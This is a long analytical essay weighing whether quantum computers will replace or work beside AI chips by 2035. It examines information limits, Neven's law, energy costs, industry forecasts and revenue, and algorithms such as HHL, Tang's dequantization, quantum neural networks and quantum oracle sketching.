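where ρ is the average of the states the sender might have used and *S* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of *n* qubits is at most *n*, and the sum after the minus sign can't be negative. The receiver therefore gets at most *n* bits from *n* qubits.

Even if 40 qubits could hold a trillion-parameter AI model, reading it out would take years. Forty qubits have about 1.1 trillion amplitudes, slightly more than the number of parameters in the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the model contains 16 trillion bits, but each measurement returns at most 40 bits and destroys the state. Reading out the model would therefore take at least 400 billion runs, or nearly 13 years at 1,000 runs a second.

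Holevo's bound doesn't rule out a quantum advantage in AI, because many useful answers are short. The factors of a large number fit in a few thousand bits, and a language model's next token takes fewer than 20. The bound is more of an obstacle to training, which produces a long list of parameters, at least if the finished model has to run on ordinary chips.

Search problems show that each added qubit does not simply double a machine's power. If it did, 300 qubits should make it easy to find the one correct string among all 2³⁰⁰ strings of 300 bits, even with no clue about where to look. The best possible quantum method takes about the square root of the number of candidates, or 2¹⁵⁰ steps, which is more than 10⁴⁵. Such a problem would remain far out of reach, despite Gelsinger's claim to More Than Moore that almost everything people can express mathematically "will now become computable".

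The doubling argument also gives absurd results when applied to IonQ's plans. Eichinger (2026), who has criticised the company's past marketing, lists its targets as 64 qubits in 2025, 256 in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027. If every qubit doubled the machine's power, going from 64 to 256 would make it about 6 × 10⁵⁷ times as powerful. De Masi counts logical qubits, of which these machines will have fewer, but the same problem appears at any sizable number. Each added qubit doubles the size of the machine's mathematical description but not its power, so any real advantage has to come from particular algorithms.

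### Neven's law

The best-known claim about the speed of quantum progress came in May 2019, when Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, said that quantum computers were gaining on conventional ones at a "doubly exponential" rate. In doubly exponential growth, the exponent keeps doubling, which gives values such as 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019) explains how Neven arrived at this. In December 2018, his team reproduced a calculation by Google's best quantum chip on a laptop. In January, an improved chip ran the same test, and the team needed a powerful desktop computer to reproduce the result. By February, it needed a million processors on Google's server network. Neven attributed the trend to two exponentials, one inside the other. The computation needed to simulate a chip grows exponentially with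 the chip's size, and the chips were improving exponentially as engineers reduced their error rates.

The law therefore measures how hard a quantum chip is to imitate. Google's test was random circuit sampling, in which the chip applies a random sequence of gates and produces strings of bits with the probabilities quantum theory predicts. The task is a fair way to show that a chip can do something conventional computers can't, but the strings have no use in AI.

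Other researchers doubted the law from the start. Andrew Childs of the University of Maryland pointed out that conventional chips and algorithms were also improving, and found it hard to say that the gap was growing doubly exponentially. Aaronson, in *Quanta of Solace*, was reluctant to fit any curve to qubit numbers that hadn't gone above about 50, though he thought the progress had put the burden of proof on people who believe large quantum computers can't work. The physicist Jonathan Dowling, in Quantum Pundit's *On The Dowling-"Neven" Law* (2019), called the law "a trivial observation" that specialists had essentially known for decades.

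Neven correctly expected a quantum chip to outperform every conventional computer on some task in 2019, and Google announced such a result that year. Researchers then narrowed the gap by finding better ways to do the task on conventional machines. In December 2024, Google introduced a chip called Willow. Neven wrote that Willow took five minutes to do a calculation that would take the most powerful supercomputer 10 septillion (10²⁵) years (Fortune, 2024). Google's *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip* says that quantum processors' lead over conventional computers is still growing at a double exponential rate.

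The numbers don't establish that. *The Google Willow thing* (Aaronson, 2024) gives Willow's size as 105 qubits, so the count roughly doubled in five and a half years. That fits exponential growth with a doubling time of about five years, but it fits a steady gain of 10 qubits a year just as well. With a steady gain, the computation needed to simulate the chip would grow exponentially, not doubly exponentially. The qubit count leaves out the fall in error rates, which lets a chip run longer calculations, but two data points can't confirm a law of this kind, whichever measure is used.

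The pace of early 2019 did not last. The computation needed for simulation went from a laptop to a million processors in two months, an increase of perhaps 100,000-fold. Even ordinary exponential growth at that rate would have raised it by a factor of 10¹⁸⁰ by the time Willow appeared, whereas Google's estimate for Willow implies a factor of something like 10³⁵. That is still an extraordinary gain on this one benchmark, but it does not show how soon a quantum computer could train a model.

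### Energy per result

Supporters also argue that quantum computers will overtake AI chips because they use so little electricity. De Masi (2025) told a committee of the US Congress in November that IonQ's machines, which use charged atoms as qubits, run at room temperature without giant refrigerators and therefore "use far less power". IonQ says that its new 256-qubit system draws less power than a rack of GPUs.

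A quantum computer usually needs much less power than a rack of AI chips. Epoch AI allows up to 1,700 watts for each H100, including cooling and networking, which would put a rack of 72 GPUs at about 120 kilowatts. Almost none of a quantum computer's power goes into the qubits. Superconducting chips have to be kept at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and the refrigerator typically draws 10 to 25 kilowatts even when the chip is idle. Machines that use charged atoms don't need that refrigerator, but they do need vacuum equipment, lasers or other controls, and sometimes cooling. IonQ's planned 10,000-qubit machine uses cryo-CMOS, control circuits designed to work at very low temperatures.

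The total also has to include conventional computers. An error-corrected quantum computer produces a stream of measurements, and a conventional processor has to work out from them which errors have probably occurred. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that Quantinuum used Nvidia hardware for this in December. PsiQuantum has described using a reprogrammable AMD chip for it, according to Observer's *How PsiQuantum Executive Chairman Jeremy O'Brien Could Sell Optical Switches With AMD* (2026). Larger machines will produce more measurements and need more of this processing.

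The fair way to compare the machines is by energy per useful result, which is power multiplied by the time the job takes. Even a complete figure for power isn't enough, because power is only the rate at which a machine uses energy. If a quantum computer draws 20 kilowatts and a rack of GPUs draws 120, the quantum computer saves energy only if it takes less than six times as long to do the same job.

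That time includes repeated runs, because many quantum algorithms produce the answer as an average over many measurements. The error in that average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so an accuracy of about 1% takes roughly 10,000 runs, and each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many. Some algorithms need fewer runs, but their calculations are longer and therefore require better qubits.

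A quantum computer's energy saving depends almost entirely on its speedup for the task, so low power consumption isn't a separate reason to expect quantum computers to take over AI. On random circuit sampling, a five-minute run on Willow at 25 kilowatts would use about 2 kilowatt-hours, while a supercomputer would have to run for 10²⁵ years. But if a quantum computer needed an hour for an ordinary matrix multiplication that a GPU finishes in a second, it would use tens of thousands of times more energy than the GPU.

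### What the rest of the argument needs

The case therefore depends on algorithms and hardware. The linear algebra premise holds only if the exponential speedups apply to calculations that AI developers need, and remain after counting the time to load the data and read out the result. De Masi told Congress that IonQ had demonstrated an advantage in "speeding up training of neural networks", but he didn't give the model size, the conventional method used for comparison or the cost. Training a small network faster in one experiment would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the method works for a model with a trillion parameters.

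For the hardware premise to hold, quantum computers need enough logical qubits to run long calculations, and they must run them fast. Rapid growth in the number of physical qubits isn't enough. IonQ accepts the first requirement. At an investor conference in June, a representative of IonQ (2026) said that until a company achieves fault tolerance, the ability to keep computing correctly despite errors, quantum computing is "not useful for many of the things that you need".

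The speedup and the hardware also have to arrive for the same task. PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Foresees Quantum Computing Growth by 2029* (2026) reports that IBM and the startup Algorithmiq claim a quantum advantage in research on the behaviour of materials. If the claim holds up, it will strengthen the case for quantum computers in physics and chemistry. But materials are a natural subject for a quantum computer because they follow quantum rules, and the text and images used to train AI models have no such connection.

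Meanwhile, conventional chips will keep improving. If they continue to become about 30% more cost-effective each year, they will be more than 10 times as cost-effective by the end of 2035. A quantum computer that only matched the cost-effectiveness of today's GPUs by then would cost more than 10 times as much as conventional chips for the same work.

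## The case that quantum computers will work beside AI chips

Many people in the computing industry expect quantum processors to become specialised machines in data centres, working alongside GPUs rather than competing with them. They think quantum processors will simulate molecules and materials while conventional accelerators continue to train and run AI.

EPRI, a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, studied how quantum computing might affect AI data centres because utilities need to know whether those centres will still require power decades from now. EPRI's *Quantum Computing and AI Infrastructure* concludes that quantum computers and GPUs are "complementary rather than competitive". GPUs do the repetitive arithmetic of AI quickly and get the same result each time, while quantum computers make many more errors and give probabilistic answers. EPRI expects GPU data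 centres to do most AI computing until at least the middle of the century.

EPRI also projects a long-term split of about 90% GPUs and 10% quantum machines, but it gives no method and doesn't say whether the percentages refer to spending, power or computation, so the projection is little more than a guess. EPRI also lists post-quantum cryptography as a job for quantum computers, although this is encryption that resists quantum computers and runs on ordinary ones. The argument about arithmetic doesn't depend on either claim.

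*How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI* also predicts that the two will coexist, and lists three obstacles to quantum machine learning. Moving ordinary data into and out of qubits is slow, conventional algorithms are already so well optimised that they are hard to beat, and nobody knows how many qubits quantum machine learning would need. The post reports that experts don't expect wide commercial use within the next decade, which covers nearly the whole period up to 2035.

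The research firm Gartner (2026) predicted in August that no company would run AI at scale on quantum hardware by 2028. It expects fault-tolerant quantum computers to remain a research project for AI through 2030, because they will have too few logical qubits. It also says that no peer-reviewed result shows a quantum advantage on AI work that companies do in production. The forecast is very likely to come true, but it doesn't cover 2031 to 2035.

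Gartner says vendors who advertise "quantum AI" usually mean small hybrid experiments or "quantum-inspired" methods that run on ordinary chips. One such method compresses language models with tensor networks, which physicists developed to simulate quantum systems. The OECD.AI post cites research in which this compression cut memory and computing needs 10- to 100-fold, often with a modest loss of accuracy. Such reductions make conventional chips harder to replace.

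Nvidia and AMD, which both sell AI accelerators, also expect quantum computers to work beside AI chips. AMD (2026) states that quantum computing "won't replace classical computing" and expects quantum machines to need more conventional computing as they improve. If AMD is right, sales of quantum computers will also bring in orders for its chips.

Some quantum companies agree that their computers will work beside AI chips, although they would gain more from replacing GPUs. De Masi, who predicted that IonQ's chip would make Nvidia's GPUs look outdated, now describes the company's computers as "designed to work with classical computing". IonQ (2026) announced in November that Nvidia would connect one of its 256-qubit systems directly to Nvidia's AI supercomputers. But quantum companies and chipmakers increasingly depend on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from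 independent experts. AMD, for example, plans to invest in PsiQuantum.

### How the machines would divide the work

When IBM and AMD began working together, IBM (2025) said that quantum computers could, for example, simulate how atoms and molecules behave, while supercomputers running AI could analyse the data.

Chemistry suits a quantum computer because the input and output are both small. The input is a list of atoms and their positions, and the output may be a single number, such as the molecule's energy. Training a language model, by contrast, involves a huge input and output. Chemists describe a molecule partly by which of its orbitals, the states available to electrons, are occupied. Each extra orbital can double the number of possible arrangements, so an exact description soon becomes too large for an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can hold the same state in roughly one qubit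 per orbital.

Conventional chips would still do much of the work on a chemistry problem. They prepare the calculation and turn it into quantum gates, control the pulses that act on the qubits, and process the measurements. AMD uses its server processors for scheduling and its GPUs for simulation. For control and error correction it uses FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, because they respond with very little delay.

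Delay matters most in decoding, when a conventional processor identifies the errors. The processor often has only microseconds to do this, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Nvidia’s CEO Is Trying to Shorten His Own Quantum Timeline*. If it falls behind, uncorrected errors can ruin the calculation. Nvidia announced NVQLink in October 2025 to address this problem. It connects GPUs to a quantum processor's control electronics so measurements and corrections can pass between them quickly.

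IBM, AMD and Oak Ridge National Laboratory launched a platform for the same kind of work on 5 November 2026. It places Umbra, an Oak Ridge computer built from AMD chips, alongside IBM's quantum computers, including the 120-qubit Nighthawk (IBM, 2026). Researchers can use it to compare error-correction methods by the number of qubits, time and conventional computing each one needs. Scott Crowder of IBM said the platform "doesn't solve everything" but should help the partners build better systems sooner (FedScoop, *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD to launch quantum error correction*). The platform is for research on hybrid computers, and the partners don't claim that it already outperforms a conventional supercomputer.

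### AI that runs quantum computers

AI already helps engineers operate quantum computers. Nvidia's Ising, a family of openly available AI models, handles calibration and decoding. In calibration, engineers run test circuits, measure the results and adjust the control signals until the qubits behave as intended. An Ising model learns from a processor's data and predicts the right adjustments, replacing much of the trial and error. Banyan Hill reports early accuracy gains of up to threefold on important tasks, though this is a best case from an investor newsletter.

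PsiQuantum (2026) developed its own machine-learning decoder, PRISM, and worked with AMD to make it fast enough to correct errors during a calculation. These tools bring useful quantum computers closer and also create more work for conventional AI chips.

### Quantum data for scientific AI

Quantum computers could improve some AI systems without running them. A quantum computer would calculate accurate energies for molecules that conventional methods handle badly. Developers would train an AI model on the results, and the model would then estimate the energies of millions of similar molecules. Both the training and the estimates would still run on ordinary GPUs. This could produce better AI for drug and materials research, but it would do little for chatbots or coding agents.

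Conventional computers already produce such data in large quantities. Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million calculations that took about 6 billion processor-hours. These calculations use density functional theory, which approximates how electrons affect one another, so a model trained on them also reproduces the approximation's errors. More exact conventional methods exist, but the computing time they need rises steeply with the size of the molecule. Microsoft researchers used such methods on small molecules to train Skala (2025), a neural network that makes density functional theory more accurate.

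Quantum computers therefore have the most to offer on molecules whose electrons affect one another so strongly that fast approximate methods are unreliable and exact ones take too much computation. These include some metal-containing catalysts, such as FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that lets bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a quantum computer with about four million physical qubits could calculate one energy for FeMoco in just under four days. At that speed, one machine would produce about 90 results a year, so developers would probably have to train a model mainly on data from fast conventional methods and use the quantum results to correct it.

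Experiments so far are much more modest. IBM and Oak Ridge have simulated magnetic materials with quantum computers linked to the Frontier supercomputer, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). With the Cleveland Clinic, they also claim the first known computations of fusion materials on a quantum computer, though that doesn't mean the results were better than a conventional computer's. PsiQuantum reports a breakthrough in simulating a class of molecules used in cancer drugs, but its researchers got that result on AMD's GPUs, using methods developed while preparing for quantum hardware. None of these results shows that training data from a quantum computer improved an AI model.

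Quantum sensors might supply useful data sooner. According to the OECD.AI post, they can detect tiny changes in magnetic fields, temperature or motion, which could give AI systems better data for diagnosing disease or finding early damage in bridges.

### Whether AI alignment researchers need quantum computing

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (2019), Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Moreno concluded that studying quantum computing in depth was unlikely to help alignment researchers with their current problems.

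Sevilla and Moreno argue that quantum computing would mainly let AI developers run certain calculations faster. Alignment researchers can prepare for faster computers without knowing how those computers work, just as they can study a neural network without being experts in GPU design. New principles for building AI would matter more to alignment researchers, but Sevilla and Moreno don't expect quantum computing to provide any.

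Inspection is a possible exception, because some alignment proposals rely on a person or a trusted program examining an AI system's internal workings, and measuring a quantum state disturbs it. Sevilla and Moreno accept that this could affect a few lines of research, including work on overseeing AI systems, but think it leaves the field's main assumptions intact. If quantum processors only simulate molecules for AI systems that run on GPUs, researchers can still inspect the AI itself.

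### Forecasts of useful quantum computers

Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, gave the best-known cautious forecast in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that 15 years would be early for "very useful quantum computers", 30 would be late, and many people would believe 20. Shares in quantum companies fell sharply. He walked the remarks back in March (Mukherjee, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says quantum computing is at an inflection point*). By June, in remarks that NVIDIA published, he expected quantum computers working with conventional ones to solve "some interesting problems in the coming years". Solving some interesting problems is a much lower standard than being "very useful", so his forecast may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

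The US government has set a nearer date. In June 2026, the Department of Energy launched Quantum Genesis, which aims to have a scientifically useful, fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2028. The department first asked companies about machines with 150 to 250 logical qubits, according to Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026). When it opened a $215 million competition in September, it set the minimum at 100 and offered bonuses for reaching 150 and 200, according to FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*. The department kept the 2028 date, but companies can now win money with a smaller machine than it first asked about.

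Even the lower target is demanding. IBM puts it at 100 logical qubits running 100,000 "hard" operations, which take especially large resources to protect from errors. IBM has demonstrated up to 70 logical qubits and 438 such operations, so the number of operations has to grow about 230-fold in two years.

Reaching the target might not make a machine useful. The department has named eight scientific problems for judging the first machines but no public benchmarks (Ivezic, 2026, *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*). The fields named in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative to Create and Deploy the World's First Scientifically* (2026) are chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics. Complete success in 2028 would therefore support the view that quantum computers will work beside AI chips, but it would provide little evidence about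 whether they can replace them.

Longer-range forecasts often use breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, as the milestone because the task is precisely defined. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Sevilla and Jess Riedel extended the exponential trends in qubit numbers and error rates, and gave less than a 5% chance that a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 before 2039. The 32 specialists in the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey were more optimistic. They gave an average chance of between 19% and 34% that such a machine would exist within ten years, depending on how their answers are interpreted.

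Such a forecast can predict too late a date if it extrapolates from hardware, because better algorithms reduce the hardware a task needs. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million physical qubits, down from the 20 million he and a colleague estimated in 2019. But a machine that can break codes may still be useless for AI, which needs different algorithms. EPRI thinks it could take 20 to 30 years for fault-tolerant quantum computers to help with even some specialised matrix calculations.

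### What the companies earn

Four of the best-known listed quantum companies had combined revenue of $188.8 million in the third quarter of 2026. The table uses results published by IonQ, Quantinuum (2026), D-Wave (2026) and Rigetti (2026). Nvidia's figure is for its own fiscal third quarter and comes from Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

| Company | Quarterly revenue |
|---|---|
| IonQ | $173.8 million |
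| Quantinuum | $9.1 million |
| D-Wave | $4.5 million |
| Rigetti | $1.4 million |
| Nvidia, data centres only | $107,600 million |

Nvidia's data centre revenue for the quarter was about 570 times that of the four companies combined. Nearly half of IonQ's revenue, $83.5 million, came from a chip factory that it bought this year. Without the factory, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1. Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October and the others' on 30 September, but this barely changes the ratio.

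The comparison shows that customers pay for GPUs today and are mostly still experimenting with quantum computers, but it is weak evidence about 2035. Rigetti's chief executive, Subodh Kulkarni, told investors that the technology was "very much in R&D phase", according to Asianet Newsable's *RGTI Stock Falls Premarket On Weak Q3, Outlook* (2026). Single deliveries also cause large swings in the figures. Asianet Newsable's *RGTI Stock Sees Its Price-Target Cut By Up To 52%* (2026) reports that Rigetti's revenue fell 73% from one quarter to the next because it booked no hardware sales. The total also leaves out Google and IBM, which fund their quantum research from other businesses.

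Early revenue can be a poor guide to later growth. In the financial year that ended in January 2016, Nvidia's data centre business earned $339 million, or about $85 million a quarter, which is less than the four quantum companies earn now, even without IonQ's factory. It has since grown more than 1,000-fold. But by 2016 researchers had been training neural networks on GPUs for years and knew that GPUs were much faster for this than ordinary processors, while quantum companies have no comparable result for AI.

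Much higher quantum revenue wouldn't show that quantum computers were replacing GPUs. If drug and materials companies bought thousands of quantum computers, the sellers could earn billions of dollars while AI developers kept buying as many accelerators as before. Sales of quantum computers to AI developers for work they now do on GPUs would be much better evidence.

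## Whether quantum algorithms speed up what AI systems do

AI developers will buy quantum computers for their current work only if a quantum algorithm can do part of it in far fewer steps. Researchers have sought such an algorithm for more than 30 years. Chang and Cerezo date the first quantum version of an artificial neuron to 1994 and write that the true capabilities of quantum machine learning are still unknown. *Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) describes a large gap between the hope that quantum computers will improve machine learning and what anyone has rigorously established.

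Some researchers try to speed up the linear algebra in conventional methods, while others train a quantum circuit in place of a neural network.

### Solving equations with the HHL algorithm

Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, gave the field its best-known exponential speedup. Their algorithm, called HHL after their initials, deals with *N* linear equations in *N* unknowns:

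*Ax* = *b*

where *A* is a matrix of known coefficients, *b* is a list of *N* known numbers and *x* is the list of unknowns. Many methods in statistics and machine learning come down to solving such equations.

HHL takes in *b* as a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of *b*, so 30 qubits can represent a billion numbers. A symmetric matrix has directions, called eigenvectors, along which it just multiplies a list by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. Solving the equations means splitting *b* into its parts along these directions and dividing each part by its eigenvalue.

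HHL does all the divisions at once. It uses a routine called phase estimation to write each eigenvalue into spare qubits. It then rotates one more qubit by an amount that depends on 1 divided by the eigenvalue, and erases the eigenvalues. If measuring that extra qubit gives 1, the other qubits hold a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of *x*. If it gives 0, the run has failed. *Quantum linear systems algorithms* (Dervovic, Herbster and colleagues, 2018) explains these steps in detail, along with amplitude amplification, which reduces the number of repetitions needed to get a successful run.

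The running time depends on the condition number *κ*, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, ignoring signs. Conventional methods take about *N*√*κ* steps when each row of the matrix has few nonzero entries. For a billion equations and a condition number of 100, that is about 10 billion steps. HHL's running time grows only with powers of log *N* and *κ*. If HHL took log₂ *N* times *κ*² steps, the same problem would take about 300,000.

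HHL's speedup is very likely real. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms*, a 2010 survey, points out that a conventional algorithm that matched HHL on every such problem could also simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which most researchers consider impossible.

### The conditions on the speedup

*Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (Aaronson, 2015) examines the many "Big Data" algorithms that grew out of HHL and how hard it is to get a genuine exponential speedup from them. HHL is exponentially faster only if four conditions all hold.

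The computer must be able to load *b* quickly. *Quantum algorithms* (2015) stresses that HHL and its descendants in data fitting and machine learning all turn one quantum state into another, so the computer must first prepare the input state.

The matrix must be sparse, meaning that each row has few nonzero entries, or have some other structure that the computer can exploit. The equations for a power grid are sparse because each junction connects to only a few others.

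The condition number, *κ*, must stay small. A tiny eigenvalue makes the division fail on most runs. If *κ* grows in proportion to *N*, the exponential speedup disappears.

Finally, the user gets the speedup only if a short answer is enough, because writing out all of *x* takes at least *N* steps on any machine. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) explains that if every unknown is 1 or −1, the output state can be used to estimate what fraction are −1.

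Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*, greatly reduced the time needed to produce a high-precision output state. The original algorithm could take about a thousand times longer to make the output a thousand times more precise, whereas the running time of theirs grows only as a power of the number of digits of precision. The other conditions remain, and training a language model fits them poorly because its weight matrices are mostly dense and the developer needs every parameter.

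### Loading the data

Preparing a quantum state from *n* arbitrary numbers takes about *n* gates. Loading a billion numbers into 30 qubits therefore takes about a billion gates, even if the calculation that follows takes only a few thousand.

Language models learn from much larger datasets. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 240 trillion bits at 2 bytes per token. A quantum computer that loaded one bit per microsecond would need about 7.6 years for a single pass. An H100 can read the same amount of data from its memory in about nine seconds.

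One bit per microsecond is a reasonable speed to assume for one input line, since Eisert and Preskill report that a round of error checks in a Google experiment took about a microsecond. A thousand parallel lines would cut the pass to under three days. But measurement destroys the loaded state, so an algorithm that needed 1,000 runs would have to reload the data for each one, which would again take 7.6 years.

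Many quantum algorithms avoid this cost in theory by assuming a quantum random-access memory (QRAM). Ordinary memory receives an address and returns the item stored there, while a QRAM would receive a superposition of addresses and return the matching superposition of items. In the usual design, the address steers a signal through a branching tree of quantum switches. For 15 trillion items, the signal passes through only about 44 levels of switches, but the tree needs roughly 15 trillion switches, and engineers would have to protect them from noise. By comparison, IonQ's planned machine for 2028 has 10,000 qubits.

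QRAM would also need a great deal of conventional hardware. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, argue that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the original problem on their own. A circuit with the data built into it can replace QRAM, but it gets longer as the data grow. Nobody has yet built a large QRAM, so speedups that rely on one are not yet available.

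### Tang's recommendation algorithm

In 2018, Ewin Tang showed that an assumption about how data is loaded can make a quantum algorithm appear to give an exponential speedup. Tang studied product recommendations, using a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product, where each entry records how much the customer likes the product. The table has low rank, meaning that a fairly small number of patterns in people's tastes nearly determine all of it.

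In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending a product to a user from a table of users' preferences. Its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size. The algorithm relies on a data structure that stores sums of the table's squared entries, which lets a quantum computer quickly prepare any row as a quantum state.

Tang realised that an ordinary computer can use the same totals to pick entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares. From a row with the entries 3 and 4, it picks the first 36% of the time and the second 64%, which are also the probabilities of the two outcomes when measuring a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8. The largest entries carry the most information about the patterns, so a small sample of rows and columns is enough to approximate those patterns. Tang's algorithm works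 only on that sample, so its running time also grows with a power of the logarithm.

Researchers call this dequantization. *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (Pere, 2025) notes that later work extended the method to clustering, regression and several other tasks. The comparison is fair because a conventional algorithm should have the same access to the data as the quantum algorithm.

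Dequantization usually leaves a smaller speedup. In *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, Kerenidis (2026) writes that the quantum advantage on these tasks falls from exponential to polynomial, though the polynomial is sometimes large. He adds that the dequantized algorithms seem slower in practice than the best conventional methods, which work on the whole table. A quantum algorithm might therefore still beat the methods people use, but Kerenidis says showing this will require large, fast, error-corrected quantum computers and an efficient QRAM.

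HHL still has an exponential speedup for sparse, high-rank matrices with small condition numbers. A language model's weight matrices are too dense for HHL, and where a low-rank approximation of them works well, an ordinary computer can exploit it too.

### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

A quantum neural network is a circuit whose gates have adjustable angles. An ordinary computer encodes one example into the qubits, runs the circuit many times and averages the measurements to get a prediction. It then adjusts the angles to reduce the loss. This approach doesn't need a QRAM because the circuit handles one example at a time.

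To adjust an angle, the computer needs the slope of the loss, or how much the loss changes when the angle does. It usually finds the slope by running the circuit with the angle shifted up and then down by a fixed amount. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that the slopes in randomly chosen circuits shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. They called the resulting flat regions of the loss barren plateaus. A random circuit spreads its state over an exponentially large space, so changing one angle barely affects the average measurement.

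If the variance of the slopes halves with each extra qubit, a typical slope with 50 qubits would be about one 34-millionth. Detecting it would require averaging measurements from about 2⁵⁰ runs, which would take about 36,000 years at 1,000 runs a second.

Designers can avoid the plateau by restricting the circuit to a much smaller part of the space. In 2023, Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that this often removes the need for a quantum computer, because if that part is small enough for training to work, an ordinary computer can often simulate the circuit. The ordinary computer may first need some measurements from a quantum device, but it can then do the training alone.

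Quantum convolutional networks, which borrow their layered design from image recognition, avoid exponential barren plateaus and had done well in tests. Kerenidis reports that Bermejo and colleagues then showed that ordinary computers can effectively simulate these networks, and that the earlier tests had used data with the kind of simplicity that makes such simulation possible.

A quantum circuit can lose its advantage even if no one can simulate it efficiently. *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2025) considers circuits whose functions are each easy to compute, although it is hard to work out which function a given set of angles produces. A developer may then be able to train a conventional model that contains all the same functions instead of using the circuit. The paper's framework also allows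 for circuits whose functions have no short conventional description.

Cerezo's argument describes a common pattern and doesn't cover every circuit. For instance, a well-chosen starting point might allow training in a region that is hard to simulate. Kerenidis claims to have designed an exception. His circuit acts on *n* qubits that hold *k* particles, and the variance of its slopes shrinks only as *k*³/*n*⁵. The best known conventional method for reproducing its output takes time that grows exponentially with *k*. At 100 particles, that method would need about 10¹⁵ operations for one output.

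An H100 can do about that many operations in one second if the calculation suits the chip, so 100 particles give only a modest margin. At 120 particles, one output would take about 1,000 H100s one second to compute, and the margin keeps growing as particles are added. Kerenidis acknowledges that theory can't show whether the functions are useful for real tasks. He works for a quantum company, and other groups have had little time to check his October preprint.

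Even a circuit with no barren plateau is slow to train. An ordinary neural network gets the slopes for all its parameters from a single backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. The standard quantum rule needs two versions of the circuit for every parameter. With a trillion parameters, one training step would take 2 trillion circuits, or 23 days at a million circuits a second, not counting repeated runs of each circuit. Kerenidis's method needs fewer circuits, but with 250 qubits and 100 particles it would still need 100,000 per step to train a model with tens of thousands of parameters.

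### Quantum oracle sketching

The strongest positive result for ordinary data comes from Zhao and colleagues at Google, Caltech, MIT and the startup Oratomic, including McClean and Hartmut Neven. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, does not need QRAM. The computer receives data one sample at a time, uses each sample to make a small change to its quantum state, and then discards the sample.

Suppose the data assign a 0 or a 1 to each of 1,000 addresses, and the algorithm needs to reverse the sign of the amplitude at every address marked 1. The computer receives 100,000 random samples. Whenever a sample shows an address marked 1, the computer rotates the phase of that address's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. Each address comes up about 100 times, so the rotations at an address marked 1 add up to about 180 degrees, which reverses the sign. The computer has then applied the whole table of 0s and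 1s to a superposition without storing the table.

Because the samples are random, some addresses come up too often and others too rarely. The number of samples needed for a total error *ε* is roughly

*N* × *Q*² / *ε*

where *N* is the number of addresses and *Q* is how many times the algorithm consults the data. Consulting the data 10 times therefore takes 100 times as many samples as consulting it once. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do better in general.

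They apply the method to three tasks. The first is estimating a property of the solution to a set of linear equations, as in HHL. The second is using a linear rule to sort items into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The third is dimension reduction, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. The data must be sparse and meet conditions similar to HHL's. Another technique reads out a small conventional model that can handle new examples without the quantum computer.

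The proven advantage is that the quantum computer needs less memory. The number of qubits it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. A conventional computer given a similar number of samples needs memory nearly proportional to the problem's size, even with unlimited computing time. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, this one doesn't rely on assuming that some problem is hard for conventional computers.

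Zhao and colleagues also prove that a quantum computer needs fewer samples and less time, but only when the data keep changing and only compared with conventional machines that don't have enough memory. A conventional computer that can hold the data takes about as long as the quantum one, and they concede that the conventional one may be faster in practice because its gates are faster.

AI developers usually have enough memory. In simulated tests on film reviews and gene activity in single cells, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the conventional methods needed 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. Even a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes, far less than a phone holds. The tests compared the quantum method only with general-purpose conventional algorithms, and methods tailored to the data might need less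 memory.

The saving would matter for problems too large for any data centre, but their data would take a very long time to stream. A dataset of 10¹⁵ numbers would fill about half the memory of 100,000 H100s. At one number per microsecond, a quantum computer would need about 32 years to receive it. Zhao and colleagues think the computer could do many of the rotations in parallel, which might shorten this greatly, but they leave a detailed estimate for later work.

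*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) explains that running the method requires a quantum state that lasts until the entire stream has arrived and a computer that can accept new data in the middle of a calculation. Most current machines run prepared jobs in batches instead.

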